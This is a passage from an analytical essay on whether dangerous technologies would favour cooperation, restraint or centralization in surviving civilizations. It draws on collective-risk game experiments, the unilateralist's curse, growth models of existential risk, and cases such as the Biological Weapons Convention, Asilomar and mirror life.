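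Changing preferences helps more here because each actor makes up a larger share of the danger. If one of nine equally dangerous states became entirely peaceful, the yearly risk would fall by about a ninth, whereas converting one of a million equally dangerous people would reduce it by a millionth. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. A change of values could therefore be enough, but it would have to be mutual, and each side would have to recognize it in the other, because a peaceful state that looks threatening may still be attacked.

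States can also avoid war without becoming friendly. They could build weapons that survive a first strike, or submit to an authority able to disarm them all. Dangerous technology would then select for restraint or centralization.

Rivalry can push even careful people into taking risks they would rather avoid. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life, and settling the matter had required ten more years of study. The leaders of the American project would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead with the test for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

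### Many small harms

Sometimes it takes a great many actors together to do much damage. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the climate several times more than they do in ours, so that people driving and heating their homes raise the temperature by 15 or 20°C. The formula for independent attackers does not apply, because the damage accumulates from ordinary behaviour.

Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that tempting half of them took 2% instead of 1%, this would prevent disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%. Bostrom bases his guess partly on how little most people give to global charities, but he concedes that they may sacrifice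 more to avoid causing harm than to do good. If so, values could offer more protection than his example suggests.

Because emissions build up slowly, a civilization facing this danger can tolerate some offenders and penalize others afterwards. Cooperation helps it survive, but taxes and fines can produce that even among people who care mainly about themselves. Bostrom's example of success with this kind of problem is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He also notes that better values could help indirectly, because slightly more benevolent people might support stronger institutions.

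### Accidents nobody foresees

In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two types of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their mistake here and not when calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His purest case of a hidden danger is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Existing analyses put the chance of this close to zero, so he thinks a disaster would more likely come from a flaw in the analysis.

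With a danger like this, even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead, because they would believe that the benefits outweighed the risks. Kindness offers little protection, since kind people can make the same mistake. Restraint about experiments that create new physical conditions makes a civilization more likely to survive, and how much people value safety and curiosity probably matters most. Too much restraint would also be ruinous. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

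The absence of past disasters is weak evidence that a civilization has been careful. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that our existence does not seem to rule out a universe in which physical disasters sterilize a typical region every 10,000 years, because we could have been very lucky.

### Finding the dangers in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention too much like a lottery. He proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people can identify the dangerous ones (Bostrom's "black balls") and avoid developing them. He responds to the objection that the map would be too complex by arguing that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine, and that the sceptics bear the burden of proof. But experts' past mistakes about what is impossible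 don't show that this map is feasible.

Mapping the dangers could itself be dangerous. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would have little experience of fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants are protected mainly by not knowing about it. Anyone who understood the danger well enough to warn others would also know how to cause it.

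Ćirković also thinks people can shrink the apocalyptic residual. He suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of it, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. He recommends deradicalization and warns that harsher surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence of the effect's size, and surveillance that stopped 90% of attacks would still reduce the danger unless it made attempts ten times as common. Ćirković accepts that deradicalization may never eliminate the residual, but argues that it would gain time.

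### Defence without better people or stronger governments

A civilization might use the time to build defences. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability can close when protective technology becomes good and cheap enough, and he recommends speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this the centre of a political programme in *d/acc* (2025). He wants technologies that keep people safe even if the people in charge are not good. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which filtered air already slows the virus and pocket devices detect it. About 60% of people wear masks when the devices sound an alert and stay at home when they test positive, and the outbreak dies away.

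Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, arguing for fast, unconstrained progress on the assumption that every black ball has an antidote. For example, vaccines and protective equipment could counter engineered viruses, and people could live further apart to limit the damage from nuclear bombs that are easy to make. Faster progress would then shorten the dangerous period between a weapon and its antidote. That much is right, since a shorter period of exposure means less accumulated risk.

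One reader replied that discovering a defence is different from deploying it, since a defence may have to work everywhere all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place. Tabarrok answered that an antidote is by definition cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon if both appear together. That definition makes the argument valid but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, allows that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely hard to defend against no matter what else a civilization has invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers it implausible.

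Sotos doubts that defences would keep up with biological attacks. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, a civilization could remain exposed for a million years. This objection applies most strongly to vaccines, because each pathogen needs its own, and less to air filtration, which removes many pathogens that nobody has identified. Sotos still advises advanced civilizations to prioritize defence.

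Other fields give no general answer about whether technology helps attackers or defenders more. The discussion of Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* mentions public-key encryption, which greatly helped defenders and which many people assumed was impossible until the 1970s. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security as a whole and nine that defenders do.

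The criticism that Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligent AI might arrive before anyone has built the defences. In response, he supports making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. That would add restraint and some central control to his programme.

Where defence does work, it weakens the link between survival and values, because measures such as air filters protect people whatever their values. But Nielsen notes that much of safety is a public good, which markets undersupply, so civilizations that can cooperate enough to fund defence still have an advantage. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how far survival depends on what people value.

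| Danger | Trait that survival rewards | Selection on values |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Centralization through limited access or policing; restraint; investment in defence | Weak: nearly everyone's values would have to change |
| Powerful actors have reasons to strike | Cooperation, restraint or a common authority | Moderate: a few changes of heart matter, but fear or force can also keep the peace |
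| Many small harms add up | Cooperation, usually backed by taxes or penalties | Weak to moderate: many people must change, but not all |
| A technology carries a hidden accident risk | Restraint about new kinds of experiment | Weak: mainly attitudes to risk and curiosity |

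## Cooperation: when a shared danger makes it pay

Selfish people tend to let others provide shared benefits, but they may have good reason to contribute if the group will lose everything unless enough members do. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game with this structure, with climate change in mind, and called it the collective-risk dilemma. It can be used to test whether dangerous technology favors cooperation.

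### When a selfish player contributes

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, define the game for N players, each of whom has an amount b and chooses whether to contribute a fraction c of it. If at least M players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, then with probability r everyone loses it.

Suppose a selfish player knows that exactly M − 1 of the others will contribute, so her own choice decides the outcome. If she contributes, she keeps b(1 − c) for certain. If she refuses, she keeps b with probability 1 − r, or b(1 − r) on average. She should therefore contribute if r is greater than c.

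Suppose the group needs M contributors to be safe. A member's contribution makes no difference if fewer than M − 1 others contribute, because the group falls short anyway, or if M or more others do, because the group is safe without her. Nobody will therefore contribute if every member expects the group to fall short even with her contribution, or if every member expects it to be safe without her contribution.

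Players are usually unsure what the others will do. If P is the probability that exactly M − 1 of them contribute, she gains on average from contributing when:

P × r > c

Even if disaster is certain to follow failure, giving up a tenth of one's wealth is worthwhile only if the chance that the contribution will decide the outcome is above 10%.

The same selfish players can settle into two patterns. If r is greater than c and exactly M players contribute, no contributor gains by stopping, because the group needs all M contributions. But if the group needs at least two contributors and has none, nobody gains by being the first.

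### What people do in the laboratory

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats Milinski's experiment, in which groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120. Each player started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. A fair share was €20, half of a player's starting money. If a group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Players who all gave their fair share would each keep €20. If nobody gave anything, each would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%, so paying was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk.

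Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50% and none when it was 10%. The players responded to the size of the risk, but half the groups still failed at 90%, when reaching the target was plainly in everyone's interest.

Cooperation also depends on how much it costs. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group missed its target. All 25 groups reached the target when it required half of their tokens, but only 64% did when it required three-quarters. Even at the higher target, a player who paid a fair share would still keep ten tokens if the group succeeded, compared with four for a player who paid nothing in a group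 that failed.

Those players could announce targets and pledge contributions, which Milinski's could not. Their pledges were not binding, but talk can change what players expect of one another. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, the rich still gave much less than the poor. Groups succeeded far more often when players could make pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to trust them.

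### Not knowing how much is enough

A group may know that disaster is possible without knowing how much effort would prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this with 500 students in groups of ten. Players bought chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to every player, but each player lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, after the players had paid, a computer picked the threshold at random from a range centred on 150.

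Suppose the group contributes just enough to reach the top of the range. A player's last expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is R chips wide, that chip reduces the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the player. It pays for itself only if R is less than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8. When the range is wider, each player does better by cutting back, even though all would be better off if nobody did.

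| Chips needed | Can self-interest sustain full cooperation? | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | Yes | 4 of 10; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | No | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | No | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | No | None; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure. Earlier research had found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference.

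The effect is weaker when players have several rounds to respond to one another. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups had an average 90% likelihood of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120, and 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. A surprise warning halfway through, which narrowed the range to $108–132, raised the likelihood to 61%, but each version had only ten groups, so the increase could be due to chance. Contributions of $22 per player would have made the warned groups completely safe, but most aimed for about $20, and only two of the ten groups reached safety.

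In the larger experiment, when the target was demanding, uncertainty reduced the share of groups that could meet the average threshold from 64% to 28%. When the target was easier, the share fell from 100% to 80%, a borderline significant difference. Uncertainty therefore makes cooperation much harder, though its effect is not always as close to total as Barrett and Dannenberg found.

For existentially hazardous technologies, the range of uncertainty could be enormous. Bostrom's estimate for weapons within anyone's reach allowed for anything from one attacker to thousands, so nobody could say how thorough the precautions had to be. But the larger the potential loss, the wider the range at which self-interest can sustain cooperation. If Barrett and Dannenberg's players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been about 158 chips, more than the widest range in the experiment.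 People who expect to lose everything may therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty, provided they believe the danger is real.

Countries can also penalize one another when the danger is too vague to deter them. Barrett and Dannenberg credit much of the Montreal Protocol's success to one such penalty, a restriction on trade between countries that joined the ozone treaty and those that did not. This made joining worthwhile even for a government that cared little about the ozone layer.

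### How cooperation spreads by imitation

The condition P × r > c describes a player who thinks ahead. Santos and Pacheco ask what happens if people simply copy whoever seems to be doing better. In their model, a large population repeatedly forms random groups. Let x be the share of people who contribute. The chance that a given person is decisive is then:

P = (N − 1)! ÷ [(M − 1)! (N − M)!] × x^(M − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − M)

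Contributors do better on average than free riders when P × r > c, so x rises when that holds and falls when it does not. (The model charges contributors the full cost even if their group then loses everything.)

In groups of six that need three contributors, each giving up a tenth of their wealth, the chance that one person's contribution is decisive (P) peaks at about 35%, when 40% of the population contributes. Contributors do better than non-contributors only if P multiplied by the risk that failure brings disaster (r) exceeds the 10% they give up, so they die out when r is below 29%. If failure always brings disaster, contributors do better as long as they make up between 12% and 74% of the population. A population that starts below 12% therefore ends up with no contributors, and one that starts above 12% settles at 74%. At a risk of 50%, these thresholds are 20% and 63%.

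Self-interest can make cooperation common, but not reliable enough for an existential danger. The share of contributors does not reach 100% because a single contribution would then almost never decide the outcome. Even at 74%, about one group in 22 has too few contributors. If a civilization faced this risk once a decade and any failure destroyed it, it would have roughly a 10% chance of lasting 500 years.

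Cooperation is harder in larger groups because each member is less likely to be decisive. If half the members must contribute a tenth of their wealth, the formula requires a risk of at least 23% in groups of four and 86% in groups of 48. Santos and Pacheco therefore suggest that many local agreements may work better than one world summit, particularly where the local risk is high and success requires most members to take part. They also find more cooperation when groups vary in size and some people belong to many of them.

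Santos and Pacheco also simulated a population of 50 in which people sometimes copy the wrong person or change their behaviour at random. When the risk is high, these accidents can push the population over the starting barrier, after which contributors are in the majority most of the time. The model leaves out punishment, reputation and choices about how much to give, any of which might increase cooperation further.

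### When the whole civilization is one group

A danger to everyone puts the whole population in one group, and in the model imitation then no longer sustains cooperation. Within any group, a free rider always ends up richer than a contributor by the cost of contributing. Contributors can do better on average only because they more often belong to groups that succeed. With only one group, free riders do better whatever the risk, so copying the most successful people drives contributions towards zero. A local agreement helps only if it reduces the common danger or protects its own members, and groups that cooperate closely may be hostile to one another.

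Among whole civilizations, survival still favours contributors, because civilizations with too few of them are more likely to die out. Imitation within civilizations and survival among them therefore work in opposite directions. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar contrast from earlier simulations with AI language models as players, in which strategies collapsed into free-riding under selection among individuals but stayed cooperative under selection among groups. Imitation is also likely to be much faster, since people can copy a neighbour within a year, while survival may take centuries to make cautious civilizations much more common. To last, cooperative civilizations need something that stops free-riding from spreading internally, such as foresight or enforceable rules.

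The model and the experiments also let people learn from losses and continue, which a civilization could not do after its own extinction. In the model, people see some groups fail and copy members of others. In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, four players receive new money each period, so they can lose some of it to a disaster and play again. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had five practice rounds before the one that counted.

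People may not learn much from smaller disasters either. In an experiment led by Milinski, simulated climate disasters raised contributions only temporarily and did not improve groups' overall success (Max Planck Society, *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*, 2026). Some players profited by holding back while others made up the shortfall.

If a civilization must succeed at the first attempt, its survival depends heavily on what its members expect of one another. In the example with certain disaster, a population that starts with 15% contributors ends up with 74%, while one that starts with 10% ends up with none. People in both populations have the same motives and face the same trade-offs. Survival would therefore select for the higher starting point, which might result from a good treaty, a trusted leader or luck, and the survivors would be no more generous than the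 people who died.

The game also assumes that extra contributions by some players can make up for others' failures. This fits emissions better than engineered pathogens, where one careless laboratory might cause a disaster. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* extends Barrett and Dannenberg's design to such "weakest link" dangers, in which every player must reach the threshold. A player then gains nothing by doing more than the least careful player. Each player has to trust all the others, which is far easier among nine states than among a million people.

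### Whether this cooperation is a value

Much of the cooperation in these experiments depends on incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited all their players from one university's general student population and placed them in groups at random, so people in the different versions probably had similar characters. Yet the share who kept their pledges fell from 98% to 18% as the threshold became less certain. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) found that a danger that contributions could not reduce left cooperation unchanged. People seem to cooperate more when doing so can avert the danger.

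Incentives do not fully explain cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players would give about $11 per group when the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Real groups gave $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for the group. The calculation treats a ten-round game as a single decision, so players may have given some of this money to encourage others to give. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many players also cared about fairness or the group.

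Such concern could matter a great deal in a large population. Suppose a player gives each other person's loss a fraction w of the weight she gives her own. Her condition for contributing becomes:

P × r × (1 + w(N − 1)) > c

In a group of a million that needs half its members to contribute, P, the chance that one person's contribution decides the outcome, is at most about 0.08%. A selfish person would so give up at most 0.08% of her wealth to prevent certain ruin, while someone who gave each stranger's loss a thousandth of the weight of her own would give up to 80%. A danger that requires effort from very many people could therefore favour civilizations whose members care slightly about strangers, at least where taxes do not already make everyone contribute. This works only if people expect the number of other contributors to be close to the number needed. If they are sure that far too few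 others will contribute, P is practically zero and the caring person would not contribute either.

Incentives also change when cooperation succeeds. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most models hold the risk fixed while behaviour changes, although people's perception of the risk probably changes too. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets risk, cost and cooperation affect one another. In this model, cooperation can last at low risk if the cost of cooperating is very low, but a collapse into universal free-riding is always possible. A civilization that made itself safe through cooperation might therefore stop cooperating.

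Norms could prevent this if people kept following them after the danger had faded. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had people play a collective-risk game for 30 days. Higher risk produced stronger norms of contributing, and these eroded less when the risk changed. But a real danger may not have the same effect. Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared behaviour before and after the arrival of Covid-19 and found that contributions, success rates and views about how much people should give mostly stayed the same. The norms in the 30-day experiment also had to last only for days, while norms that shaped an advanced civilization's values would have to last for generations after they were needed.

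## Restraint: giving up dangerous capabilities

A civilization can show restraint by declining to develop a technology, to use one it already has, or to grow in wealth, population or territory.

Not developing a technology protects against the widest range of dangers. If nobody works out how to make a pathogen at home, no murderous individual can make it, and an experiment that nobody runs can't go wrong. But people have to recognize the danger before the technology exists. Bostrom would discourage research on laser isotope separation, for example, because it could produce weapons-grade uranium with less energy and smaller plants. The benefit, slightly cheaper nuclear power, would hardly make up for that risk. He thinks the order of invention matters even if people eventually invent everything they can, though delay alone won't remove a danger that has no adequate defence.

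Choosing not to use a dangerous technology can work when only a few actors have it and can control it, as with the norm against using nuclear weapons. But the capability remains, so an accident, a theft or a change of government can still cause a disaster. This kind of restraint is also little help against a weapon that millions of people could make.

A civilization that stops growing limits harms that increase with the size of its economy, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and may avoid some conflicts over territory. Some writers expect long-lived civilizations to stop growing for reasons like these. But ending growth doesn't make a country's existing weapons safer.

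### Why restraint is hard to keep up within a civilization

Restraint may help a whole civilization survive while putting the people who practise it at a disadvantage. If giving up a technology lowers a country's annual growth by one percentage point, after a century its economy will be little more than a third of the size it would otherwise have been. Rivals that kept the technology may by then be able to dictate terms to it. Selection among civilizations could take more than a century to make restraint common.

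Giving up a dangerous capability may not even reduce the danger. Bostrom argues that one actor's extra caution may not help much when powerful states have reasons to attack. It does almost nothing about weapons that anyone can obtain or harms that many people cause together. It could prevent an accident that the actor would otherwise have caused, but only if less careful actors don't soon acquire the same technology.

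Restraint can also fail among people who are not rivals and have the best intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who could each start the same project, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if she estimates that the project's value is above zero. Her estimate equals the true value V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors. If the project is harmful, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

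1 − F(−V)^N

Here F(−V) is the chance that a single actor correctly judges the project to be harmful. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Whether the project goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is far too optimistic.

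Much depends on how many of the actors have to agree. The table applies the same assumptions to five actors under three rules.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful project (value −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

The actors have the same motives and judgement in every row. A civilization could therefore become much safer from this kind of mistake by changing its rules of consent, without anyone in it becoming more careful. The advantage shrinks if the actors' errors are not independent, since five people who rely on the same flawed study will tend to be wrong together. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the curse is reversed when any single actor can block a project, as the five permanent members of the United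 Nations Security Council can. One actor's mistake can then stop a project that is worth doing.

Actors who can't consult one another can still correct for the curse. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so she should ask how good the project is likely to be if hers is the most optimistic estimate. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, each of two actors should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. If four actors followed this advice, the chance that any of them would start the harmful project in the example would fall from 50% to about 9%. Sharing evidence might work better, but sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous.

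Bostrom and colleagues mention the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody. When war began, he broke that vow because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat.

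*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. People who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. This is a good reason not to require unanimity for everything, but it is weaker evidence about existentially hazardous technologies, because if a unilateral act had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

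### When wealth makes people cautious

Economists have described how restraint could develop without selection among civilizations. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them compared with staying alive, so they may pay more for safety.

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, starts with a "Russian roulette" model. Each generation chooses whether to do research. If it does, its consumption usually grows by a fraction g, but with a small probability π the research kills everyone in that generation. Research is worthwhile, to a close approximation, when:

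g > π ÷ (1 − π) × value of life relative to consumption

The last term depends on diminishing returns to consumption, which economists measure with a number, γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. If γ is less than 1, the value of life only keeps pace with consumption, and a society that finds the gamble worthwhile continues to take it. If γ is 1 or more, the value of life rises faster than consumption, and a rich enough society stops gambling.

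If γ is 2 and each round of research raises consumption by 2% but has a 0.1% chance of disaster, people stop once they consume about 21 times as much as they need for life to be barely worth living. If the chance of disaster is 0.01%, they continue until they consume about 200 times that minimum. The people in this model care nothing for their descendants, and stop because by then they have a lot to lose and little to gain from more research.

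Jones adds a second kind of invention, which saves lives. When γ is above 1 + β, where β measures how strongly spending on safety reduces deaths, scientists and workers move from improving consumption to improving safety. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly, perhaps at 1% a year instead of 4%. Jones estimates that 1 + β is about 1.3 or less. Many estimates of γ are higher, though some are below 1.

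Jones also finds that research has been shifting in the direction the model predicts. Health accounted for about 7% of American research spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. He acknowledges other possible explanations. The evidence also may not apply to existential dangers. Medical care mostly protects the buyer, while protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, so a society could spend heavily on hospitals and still neglect laboratory safety.

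Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the idea to the survival of civilization. Let A be the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and let x be the share of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The hazard rate is:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

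Better technology raises the hazard rate, and sacrifices for safety lower it. The model assumes that the second effect is stronger (β > α, where β is a different quantity from Jones's), so when technology improves, people can become safer without consuming less than before. If they couldn't, they would eventually have to choose between catastrophe and giving up almost all consumption.

A single planner chooses x. At first people are poor, so the planner gives up no consumption and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, when people are richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after similar curves economists have drawn for pollution.

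Even if the hazard rate falls, the probability of surviving indefinitely can still be zero. That probability is exp(−X), where X is the hazard rate summed over all future years, so it is above zero only if X is finite. In this model, that requires γ to be greater than 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow to keep X finite. If γ is less than 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. In an illustration with γ at 1.5 and technology improving by 2% a year, the hazard rate is now about 0.1% a year and starts falling in about 25 years, and the probability of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is about 65%.

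Patience adds to the effect of wealth. A planner who discounts the future less places more value on preventing its loss, so she sacrifices more and starts earlier. With the numbers in the illustration, halving the discount rate would eventually lower the hazard rate by about 43% at any given level of technology. But patience can't replace diminishing returns, because γ must exceed 1 whatever the discount rate.

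The model also gives reason to doubt that stopping growth is the safest choice. If the danger comes from possessing technologies, a civilization that stops developing faces the same risk of destruction every year and is certain to be destroyed eventually. Stopping is safest if the danger comes only from inventing new technologies. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Their conclusion is about overall growth, and they still see a case for restricting particular dangerous technologies.

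The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly causes the most worrying risks, that spending more on safety may not be enough, and that real societies may not choose the best policy. The 2024 version answers the first objection by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology. The third is harder to answer because the model assumes a single planner who has no rivals and without whose consent nobody can act. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their results.

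If the model is roughly right, civilizations could become cautious by getting rich, and far more of them could do so than the limits on selection by survival would allow. The model also implies that civilizations in which consumption keeps its appeal (γ of 1 or less) would all eventually destroy themselves, even with perfect policy, so every civilization that lasted indefinitely would have a γ above 1. This is much closer to selection for values than anything in the collective-risk games, but an observer could infer from it only how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal for the survivors, not what they want or whether they are kind.

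### Biological weapons

People have given up dangerous biological capabilities, or tried to, in several cases. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

Low military usefulness is a better explanation than enforcement or moral revulsion for why the United States gave up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. It also had little interest in encouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Enforcement can't explain the decision, because the treaty banning biological weapons provided for no inspections. Moral revulsion probably helped, but many people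 also found nuclear weapons revolting, and the United States kept those.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat, worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

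Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons useful enough to justify breaking the treaty, and nobody could stop them. Their secrecy suggests they expected other countries to condemn them, so the norm had some force, but it did more to make them hide the program than to limit it. There is no good evidence that they used the weapons in war after signing. They therefore showed restraint in using them but not in developing them, and the program still endangered the people of Sverdlovsk.

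### The Asilomar pause

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified microbe might spread disease. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The American government issued guidelines the following year and later relaxed them as the fears began to seem exaggerated.

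Values mattered more here than in the case of biological weapons. The scientists paused exciting experiments even though no law required it. But they gave up little, because the pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and no large industry yet depended on them. They also had a selfish reason to pause, since they hoped to avoid stricter rules written by outsiders. Government funding later gave the guidelines some force.

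Asilomar shows that a small profession can agree to pause its research. It is little evidence that the pause saved anyone, since the feared microbes never appeared. The pause also did not bind governments that wanted weapons. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, its biological weapons organization, partly to exploit the new genetics.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same handedness for its main components. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists worry that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize or destroy mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned of the danger, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific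 community has taken up the warning.

Nobody has made a mirror organism, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organization RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" making one would be a very bad idea. Ireland writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide how far that research can go before it brings them too close to making a living mirror cell.

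In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology. The Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026), in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial*, reports that violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover privately funded work. As of September, no government had banned mirror life by law, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was appropriate.

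Shared values probably explain most of the restraint so far, but researchers have given up very little. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism, and researchers can pursue many of the medical benefits with mirror molecules alone. The organism also looks like a poor weapon, because an attacker could hardly protect its own people and crops. That would discourage most governments but not someone who wanted to destroy civilization.

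Agreement among today's experts may also offer less protection once more people have the necessary skills, because a single laboratory that wrongly judged the work safe could cause a disaster.

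## Centralization: world government, surveillance and a single decision-maker

Voluntary restraint protects a civilization only while everyone who could cause a disaster chooses not to. A strong enough authority could forbid dangerous work and stop anyone who tried it. Concentrating power also reduces the number of actors whose decisions could destroy everyone, and a ruler without rivals doesn't have to compete with anyone to develop dangerous technology first.

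*What is a Singleton?* lists a democratic republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine as possible forms of a singleton, the extreme case of centralization. These forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and the scramble for empty stars in Hanson's model. A government that ruled only the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

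### Watching everybody

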